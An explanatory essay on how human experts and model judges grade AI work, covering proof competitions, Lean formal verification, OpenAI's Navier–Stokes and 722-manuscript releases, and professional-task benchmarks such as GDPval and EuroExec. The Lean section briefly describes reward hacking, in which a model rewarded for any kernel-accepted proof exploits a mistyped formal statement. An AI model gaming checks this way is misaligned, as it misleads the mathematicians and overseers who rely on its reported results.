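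Suppose a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and a system believes its proof has a probability p of being correct. Its expected score from submitting is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is positive only if p is above one half. The rule penalizes a system that can't tell its good proofs from its bad ones, and it leaves referees with fewer hopeless proofs to read.

| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
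|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | One prompt | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege submitted only five solutions, three of them correct. MerLean did worse than the plain model it was built on, so a harness doesn't always help. ProofCouncil got two extra answers correct but cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone, according to First Proof (2026).

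The writing improved less than the mathematics. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's responses had negative average scores. In the second round, several solutions to problem 2 followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz without crediting it properly, some even using its labels. One system omitted the paper from a bibliography that cited two older works on the same subject. The referees still passed that system's solution because the mathematics was correct.

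### How accurately people and models grade proofs

A grader's accuracy depends partly on what counts as a correct proof. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applies two standards. In an olympiad-style solution, leaving out a difficult argument is a substantial error even if the final answer is right. In a *First Proof* solution, the same omission is minor if the solution states the missing claim and gives a coherent approach to proving it that nobody has shown to fail. A grader could therefore be correct to reject a proof under the first standard and to accept the same proof under the second.

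Studies usually treat human grades as the standard, so they seldom measure how accurate those grades are. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well automatic graders match experts on university-level proofs, employed 48 people with advanced training in mathematics or theoretical computer science, who spent more than 1,000 hours grading. Where possible, two of them graded each problem and a third settled disagreements. For *RMA* (2026), at least three experts independently judged solutions to each problem from the first round of *First Proof*, and the verdict was inconclusive unless they all agreed. Both procedures make a careless verdict less likely, but they can't reveal an error that every expert missed.

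The referees in the second round of *First Proof* disagreed fairly often. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned their reports into a test for model judges. It excluded one system whose solutions were full of errors, presumably Momus. From the other three systems' 29 solutions, it kept the 16 on which referees agreed, of which 13 were flawed and 3 were correct.

The referees probably disagreed mainly over whether a good solution was flawless or needed minor revisions. The editors had failed exactly 13 of those 29 solutions, which suggests that the referees agreed on all the failures. Physicians similarly agreed on which answers were acceptable but not on how good they were.

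Only 3 of the 16 proofs in the test are correct, so a model judge that rejected all of them would still be right 81% of the time. The percentage of right verdicts is therefore a poor measure of a judge's ability. A harder test is whether the judge finds the 24 specific errors that the referees identified.

*Theoria* (2026) tests model judges on exam questions rather than research proofs. Its method checks each solution's reasoning step by step and certifies the solutions it accepts. It certified 105 of about 185 solutions, and 96 of those 105 (91.4%) matched the exam's answer key. Two models that judged each solution as a whole and certified the same number did slightly better, at 92.4% and 93.3%.

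Certifying only the solutions that all three methods accepted raised the figure to 97.0%. Wrong approvals fell from nine to two, but correct ones also fell, from 96 to 65. These figures are based on final answers, so a correct answer with a faulty argument would count as a success. Some of the nine supposed errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since a panel of four models couldn't reach a clear verdict on several of them.

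Model judges also struggle with research proofs, but for different reasons. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an invalid proof for problem 7 of the first round by an AI system called Aletheia. The proof contains a well-hidden error, and the checker, GPT-5.4, had difficulty refuting it because counterexamples were hard to find online. The checker could also object to a harmless omission. Specialists working on that problem assume that certain groups are "linear", though not all such groups are, and a model that doesn't know this convention may report the unstated assumption as a flaw. To test whether the checker could find the real error, the researchers wrote the convention into the proof and removed a second argument that depended on the first.

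People submitted 228 solutions to the Ramanujan Challenge, many of them written with AI. The solutions used ordinary language, computer algebra and Lean. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes an AI-assisted procedure for judging them, which gives the written proof and the code separate verdicts. The procedure also classifies each solution by the least formal method it relies on, because a proof with 99 steps in Lean and one unverified calculation is only as reliable as that calculation.

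### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematical statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. In ordinary programming, a type is a category such as "whole number" or "text", and the computer reports an error if someone supplies text where a number belongs. Lean checks proofs in the same way, reporting an error if a proof does not have the type of the statement it is meant to prove.

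Suppose `h` is a proof that A implies B, and `a` is a proof of A. Lean treats `h` as a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B, so the expression `h a`, called a proof term, is a proof of B. To check the term, Lean confirms that `h` takes a proof of A and that `a` is one. If `a` were a proof of some other statement, the types would not match and Lean would reject the term. A research proof may contain millions of these steps, but the computer checks each one mechanically in the same way.

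A small program called the kernel checks each proof. People rarely write proof terms by hand. They use commands that search for the next steps, or they ask a language model to write the whole proof. None of that software has to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. If a model writes 10,000 faulty proofs and one correct one, the kernel accepts only the correct one.

A kernel could not have found the proof, but persuasive writing has no effect on its check. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to inspect, and a second, independently written checker can repeat the work. Users also have to look for gaps, because Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or add an assumption as an axiom. Lean can list the axioms on which a finished theorem depends.

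### A true theorem about nothing

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't tell whether that statement is the one a mathematician had in mind. Consider this one:

```
theorem surprise (f : ℕ → ℕ)
    (h : ∀ n, f (n + 1) < f n) : 1 = 2
```

Here `f` is an endless sequence of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the hypothesis `h` requires each term to be smaller than the one before it. The conclusion is that 1 equals 2. Lean accepts a short proof of this theorem.

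To see why, suppose the sequence starts at 3. The next term can be at most 2, then at most 1, then 0, and the fifth term would have to be smaller than 0, which no natural number is. The same happens with any other starting value, because each step lowers the sequence by at least 1:

f(n) ≤ f(0) − n

At n = f(0) + 1, the right-hand side is −1, so the hypothesis is contradictory and no such sequence exists. A contradiction implies every statement, including 1 = 2. The theorem, that 1 = 2 if such a sequence exists, is therefore true but uninformative.

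The trick is easy to spot when the conclusion is as absurd as 1 = 2. Suppose instead that the conclusion is a serious conjecture about decreasing sequences of positive numbers, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, but someone has typed ℕ (the natural numbers) instead of ℝ (the real numbers). The intended theorem might be very hard to prove or even false, while the typed version has a proof of a few lines. A model rewarded for any proof that the kernel accepts is likely to find that short proof, which would be another case of reward hacking.

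One defence is to prove that at least one example satisfies all the hypotheses. The attempt fails with ℕ, which exposes the mistake, while the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4 works with ℝ. But this test misses some wrong statements, because hypotheses can be consistent and still not describe what the author meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The claim that n − 1 is smaller than n therefore fails at n = 0, and a program could report that it had refuted a conjecture when it had only found this quirk.

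Someone who knows the subject still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. That is usually far less work than reading the proof, and specialists can do it even if they can't follow the argument that Lean has checked.

### Open problems with a machine as referee

Epoch AI's Erdős set, released in September 2026, benefits from this division of labour because Epoch has to settle the formal statements of the 68 problems only once, however many proofs models submit. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems in a run with a fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts.

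Those results are about 3% and 7% of the set, so it can still measure plenty of progress, while the same model has few problems left to solve in FrontierMath's Tier 4. The difference between two and five also means that a score on this set is hard to interpret without knowing how much computing the model used.

Lean's kernel can't confirm that a problem was open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. Formal proofs of all ten would have passed the check without adding anything new to mathematics.

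### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, or whether the equations can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down within a finite time. The company published a written proof and a Lean formalisation. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, finding the proof took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

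Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but struggled to learn from its 166 dense pages. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research. He thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford also found it very difficult to learn anything from it.

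Belief in the proof after two weeks does not replace a completed referee's report. But with a Lean version available, the most important remaining check is whether its definitions of a smooth flow, the flow's energy and the equations match those in the Clay Institute's problem. Specialists can make this comparison without reading all 166 pages.

Lean can't settle who deserves credit for a proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been close to a solution of their own. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the mathematicians in dispute with OpenAI had published Lean formalisations. They accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies, according to *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*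 (24tv.ua, 2026). Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a partial result towards the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims when the manuscripts were released, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers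 Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

| Status of the release | Figure |
|---|---|
| Main results with a Lean formalisation | About 42% |
| Results published without full verification, according to a company representative | About 50% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn on 7 October | 3 |
| Manuscripts revised | 14 |
| Manuscripts remaining | 719 |

*An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) gives the figure for Lean, and *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* (Fakti.bg), citing Retraction Watch, gives the company representative's estimate. If 42% of the results have formal proofs, 58% don't, so OpenAI may have fully verified a few results another way, or the two figures may count different things. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and it promises to publish corrections and formalise more of the results.

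The three withdrawn papers failed because of one sign error, which invalidated an argument in the first and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI says it found the problem in an internal audit. After one day, corrections had affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, which is only a minimum for the number that contain errors.

The number of problems attempted affects how far readers should trust the unformalised results. A checker that works well on a balanced test can still approve many wrong proofs when most of the candidates are wrong. Suppose a model solves 400 of 4,000 problems and writes plausible but wrong proofs for the rest. A checker that approves 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones would approve 380 correct proofs and 180 wrong ones, so almost a third of the approved proofs would be wrong. OpenAI's true figures may be much better, since a good model often admits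 failure.

Human referees could not quickly make up the difference. In the second round of *First Proof*, thirty referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take around 1,100 days, more than four years of full-time work for one person. In practice, the manuscripts would need many referees from different fields, and any longer than *First Proof*'s 12-page limit for solutions would take more time.

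Some manuscripts are also hard to read. In an article for The Conversation, summarised by 24tv.ua, Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on a problem that had long interested him. He found the paper so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the famous results, and its answer described the proof as a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence against the result, because a model that rejects every extraordinary claim will usually be right without having found an error.

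Before the release, OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study. The group had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing used but not the prompts or the model's name, and the group has not endorsed the findings.

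### Whether formal checking makes expert judgement unnecessary

The argument for formal checking is strongest where there are too many proofs to read. Free Press Journal makes this point about the October release, whose volume could otherwise overwhelm human referees. A kernel can check every step of a long calculation without fatigue, and such a check would have caught the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three papers. If the formal statement is right, a mathematician has little reason to doubt the theorem just because nobody has read the proof.

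Mint argues instead that independent mathematicians must still assess the findings, their assumptions and their significance. Techno-Science likewise notes that a formal proof does not show that a result is new or that the question was important. In June 2026 the International Mathematical Union endorsed the Leiden Declaration, which warns that AI companies are bypassing peer review and threatening "the integrity of proof and attribution" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

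These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different parts of a referee's work. Software can take over the search for a faulty step, where people are slow and a stronger model can mislead them. It can't determine whether a statement matches what its author meant, whether an older paper already contains the result, or whether the result matters. Models may come to help with these questions too, as GPT-5 did by finding the papers that Bloom had missed. But a kernel can't check their answers, so people would still have to judge them.

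Importance is particularly hard to grade, because it depends on what other mathematicians later do with a result. The Komlós conjecture is a recent example. It holds that the vectors in any collection, each of length at most 1, can be given plus or minus signs so that no coordinate of their sum exceeds a fixed constant, however many vectors there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (November 2026) recounts what happened after Guo, Fang and Lu released a proof that required heavy machinery. Akbas and Sra, with AI assistance, lowered the constant from about 7.5 to about 6.9. Others found that most of the machinery was needed only for the best constant, and Karingula and Lovett found a more elementary proof. Bansal then wrote a simplified account of a third, algorithmic proof and explained how it differs from earlier attempts.

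## Professional work without an answer key

A market-entry plan or a legal memo has no definite standard of correctness, unlike a mathematical proof, which has one even if few people can apply it. The results of such work may take years to appear or depend mostly on luck. Researchers who study it therefore have to rely on specialists' judgement, with no test suite or confirmed diagnosis to check that judgement against.

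### Comparing finished work

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes the 1,320 tasks in *GDPval*, which come from 44 occupations and involve producing work such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

The human grading covered 220 of the tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three professionals from the occupation compared each attempt with a human expert's work, with neither labeled. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. In later results, the top model won or tied roughly 74%, so graders preferred the human's work only about a quarter of the time. Counting ties in the model's favor raises its score a little, since two equally good contestants would both score above 50%.

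OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark. That is OpenAI's own figure, and without the underlying scores it doesn't show whether professionals prefer the model's work to a person's.

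Graders can prefer one piece of work for fairly superficial reasons. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, but GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to inspect its files before submitting them, black squares disappeared from its PDFs and its win rate rose by 5 points. The people who wrote the tasks averaged 14 years in their professions, but noticing a black square doesn't require that experience. The blinding was also imperfect, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes gave its own name.

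The 71% agreement between graders needs some care too. Each grader gave the model 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and for any two graders

agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

Two graders who scored at random in the same proportions would agree at least 50% of the time on this measure, so 71% agreement corresponds to a kappa of at most 0.42. Agreement was highest for the weakest models. OpenAI says this is because people can more easily tell weak work from a human's and are less likely to prefer it, but chance agreement also contributes, as in the German medical study. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, so random verdicts in those proportions would agree 78% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50% for a model that wins half.

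OpenAI also had other professionals review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The second grader preferred the model's work in 23% of these ratings and called it bad or catastrophic in about 29%. The most common verdict was that the model's work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. One professional's verdict on a close pair is evidently not very reliable by itself.

### What the prompt leaves out

Critics of *GDPval* have mainly objected to how much help its prompts give. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the research firm SemiAnalysis argues that gathering the relevant facts is a large part of a real job and that *GDPval* supplies them all in advance. OpenAI's own results support this. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, because it struggled to work out the missing context.

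SemiAnalysis released its own test, GDPx, in November 2026. In its finance example, a model has to find the facts of a private equity deal among about 2,000 files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 12% of the tasks and that every model scored zero in law.

These scores don't contradict the 74% on *GDPval*, because GDPx counts the tasks a model completes successfully, while *GDPval* compares the model's work with a person's. Neither report says how many of the GDPx tasks a professional would complete in the eight hours allowed. The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and so have some interest in showing how much models still have to learn.

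Some researchers have replaced *GDPval*'s graders with models, which is much cheaper. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of economic value per unit of energy, uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to decide whether a system's work matches or beats the expert's. Three small models gave the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time, but that check compared the models only with one another, so it can't show whether professionals would agree with them. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with professionals 66% of the time and did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models. OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for professional graders.

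### Executive decisions and their checklists

Professionals are far ahead of models in *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026). The team, from the company Sovrano AI, recruited 47 specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management. The specialists wrote 413 questions about European business decisions, drawing on cases they had worked on. For each question, the writer also listed five to ten things that a good answer should do.

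Six models answered every question. Two specialists graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored five qualities, such as reasoning and clarity, from 1 to 5. They also marked each checklist item as met, partly met or missed, and ranked the answers. An answer counted as solving the question if it averaged at least 3 on the qualities and met at least 60% of the checklist. The grading took more than 4,000 hours.

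| | Solved, all 413 | Solved, 33 with human answers | Quality, same 33 | Checklist, same 33 | Ranked first, same 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 4.04 | 54.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 3.80 | 51.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 3.62 | 46.6% | 3.0% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 3.05 | 36.9% | 1.5% |

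Arnal and colleagues compare the experts' score of 92.4% with Fable 5's 56.9%, but the experts answered only 33 of the questions. Fable 5 solved 39.4% of those 33, so the gap on the same questions is wider than the published one.

However, the experts had a large advantage. The people who wrote the 33 answers had also written the questions and therefore the checklists, so unlike the models, they knew what the graders would look for. The scores fit this explanation well, since the human answers were only 0.29 points ahead of Fable 5's on quality but 40 percentage points ahead on the checklist. By contrast, physicians' answers in ClinConsensus met only about a third of the criteria.

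It can be hard to guess what is on a checklist. In one question, a German grocery chain must choose between three growth plans, one of which involves automation. The checklist includes discussing the reputational and political risks of job cuts, which are not mentioned in the question. An experienced executive might well think of these risks, but an answer could be sensible without them.

The selection of questions also worked against the models. Question writers had to revise a question or its checklist until Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, met at most 60% of the checklist on average, which took about 30 attempts. No similar rule removed questions that people found easy.

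The rankings are better evidence that the human answers were good. Two other specialists, who did not know which answer was human, ranked it first 74% of the time, compared with about 14% expected by chance. They had also marked the checklist, which may have influenced their rankings. In a fairer test, a second specialist would answer each question without seeing its checklist.

### How far two executives agree

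Arnal and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Two graders' rankings of the same six answers had an average tau of 0.34. Six answers form 15 pairs, so if there are no ties, two graders put about 10 of the pairs in the same order on average. That is two-thirds, close to *GDPval*'s 71%, although the tasks and graders were quite different.

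Two graders gave one answer to the grocery question similar checklist scores, 2 and 1.5 out of 8, but their quality scores for it averaged 4.2 and 1.8. Both saw what was missing, but they disagreed widely about how much it mattered.

With enough questions, such differences largely cancel out, and about 150 questions were enough to rank the six models reliably. A company choosing a model can therefore learn something from a large panel even if no single grader is very reliable. But the company can't use that ranking to decide which of two particular plans to follow.

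The team then had a model judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, grade the same answers.

| Model | Quality: people | Quality: model judge | Checklist: people | Checklist: model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
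| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked the models in the same order as the people did but spread their scores further apart. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.10 points on the human quality scores and 1.82 on the judge's. Arnal and colleagues conclude that the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst. The judge also gave every model a lower checklist score than the specialists did, so it was not simply lenient.

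The 0.40-point difference for Fable 5 has at least two possible explanations. The judge may have overrated fluent answers, or the specialists may have been unable to see how good some answers were and given them middling scores, which would pull the models' averages together. Without an independent measure of quality, it is impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right. The same uncertainty applies to model judges in medicine, although a confirmed diagnosis can sometimes resolve it.

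The judge's rankings also agreed with an individual specialist's (tau of 0.47) better than two specialists' agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as an artefact of the judge's more widely spread scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because tau depends only on the order of the answers, not on how far apart their scores are. The judge may have been more consistent than a single person. But a judge that recognised each model's style and always ranked Fable 5 first and Mistral Large last would also do well on this measure, without assessing the individual answers.

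### Research graded by the people who asked the question

Hired specialists usually first see a question when they grade an answer to it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used graders who had already spent months on the question. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and extra computing for experiments.

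The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

Their objections show what months of work on a question can add to a grader's judgement. The agent working on tabular data had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this "proof by example". He could also name the earlier papers whose contribution the agent had largely repeated. A hired specialist might have found the same faults, but would first have had to learn which experiments were worth running and search for the earlier work. Both reviewers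 recognised the agents' first ideas as similar to their own early ones, so they had some experience of where those ideas led.

Conference reviewers seldom have that advantage. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree about 63% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), so the actual 75% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.33.

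Having a stake in the question can also bias a grader. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. These biases probably didn't decide the outcome, because the faults were obvious. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one had no figures in its main text.

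AI reviewers found many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, but it mostly returned a "weak reject" and listed the fatal objections among many minor ones. Because both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the tool can tell good papers from bad ones or rejects everything.

The same limitation applies to the human reviewers, who never had to judge a good paper that took a route they had rejected. In the second round of *First Proof*, three mathematicians serving as referees did approve a proof that differed from the authors' own, but they could verify it step by step. An author's loyalty to another method could matter much more in judging a choice of datasets or experiments.

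The study covered only two questions, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general. In a repeat of the tabular task, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in most of the same ways, although it did find realistic data to test its method on. Stronger models have appeared since, and the team plans to test some of them on a larger set of papers.

### Different from the reference, but not worse

The original authors could decide that an unfamiliar answer was good. A grader who only compares an answer with a reference has no such freedom. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 volunteers compare ten models' answers to 62 questions with one reference answer per question, which experts had written and reviewed. The volunteers rated each answer from 5 (completely faithful to the reference) to 1 (completely unfaithful), and the team converted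 the ratings into a deviation:

deviation = (5 − rating) / 4

Claude Sonnet 4.5 deviated by 47.0% on average and Gemini 3 Flash by 49.4%. The other eight systems deviated by 77.6% to 80.5%, which corresponds to ratings of about 1.8 or 1.9.

Aledhari and colleagues say that an open-ended question can have several valid answers and that a high deviation does not necessarily mean low quality, so these figures are not error rates. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, deviated by 80.6% on the coding questions, although GPT-5.2 was one of the two models Sakana AI used in its December 2025 contest win.

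Suppose the reference for the grocery question recommended a joint venture in Italy, and a model made a stronger case for investing in Germany. A volunteer following the instructions would have to rate the answer as mostly unfaithful, giving it a 2 and a deviation of 75%. A weaker answer that repeated the reference's advice could get a 5. Because the top score is for matching the expert, the scale can't show that a model did better. The better a model's original ideas are, the more the scale understates its ability.

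The volunteers agreed with each other (intraclass correlation 0.84) much more than the specialists in *EuroExec* did. But they were answering an easier question, whether two texts have the same content, so their agreement is little evidence of which answer is better. The blinding was also weak, because the volunteers had collected the answers from the models' websites themselves before rating copies with the models' names removed.

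The team argues that writing style alone can't explain the results, because the gap between the two leading models and the rest varied from 0 to 73 points across questions whose references had the same neutral style. That is a fair point about style, but many of the low-rated answers could still have been different from the references and equally good. The team suggests using several references for each question in future work, which would help if the references took approaches that really differ.

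Commercial rankings can have the same flaw. Pearl's press release *Top AI Models Still Fall Short of Expert Judgment* (2026) reports that no model exceeded 73% "expert alignment" and concludes that the best systems may be levelling off below expert level. If alignment means closeness to the expert's answer, as the name suggests, a model that surpassed the experts would also score below 100%. *GDPval* avoids this problem because its graders can prefer the model's work to the expert's.

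### Time, context and a stake in the question

Specialists in these studies could still recognise work with clear faults, and large panels could rank models consistently. But specialists were much less reliable at choosing between two competent pieces of work. None of the studies establishes whether they can choose reliably when both pieces are better than their own work.

More time should help, but it quickly becomes the main cost of using a model. On average, a professional took 109 minutes to grade a *GDPval* task for the first time, compared with 404 minutes to do one. If a professional tries a model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough, the expected time is

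model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of its comparisons, so its total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. A model that always won would reduce the total to about 114 minutes, nearly all of it review. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer can tell when the work is good enough, so a hasty review may save time only by letting mistakes through.

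The *EuroExec* graders may have been short of time despite the 4,000 hours. They spent about five hours on each set of six answers, and Arnal and colleagues report an average response length of around 7,500 words. If that is the length of one answer rather than all six, a grader would have had to read 150 words a minute for the full five hours, with no time to check figures.

Extra time does little to help a grader who can't see the material behind an answer. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that could be found only by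 combining several sources. Even a very experienced grader who sees only the finished report would probably catch the weaker models' mistakes but miss those of the stronger models.

Writing down the criteria can pass on some of this context. In Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, specialists in finance and law wrote a rubric for each question, typically with 16 or 17 criteria, and two experts agreed 79.6% of the time. A model judge agreed with the experts about as often. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of, and *EuroExec* shows how much that can favour answers written by the rubric's author.

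A grader who has spent months on a question knows the earlier work and the likely errors, but may also mistake a different approach for a bad one. Graders from a rival team that had worked on the same question could help separate the effects of expertise and bias, since they would have much of that knowledge without being attached to the original method.
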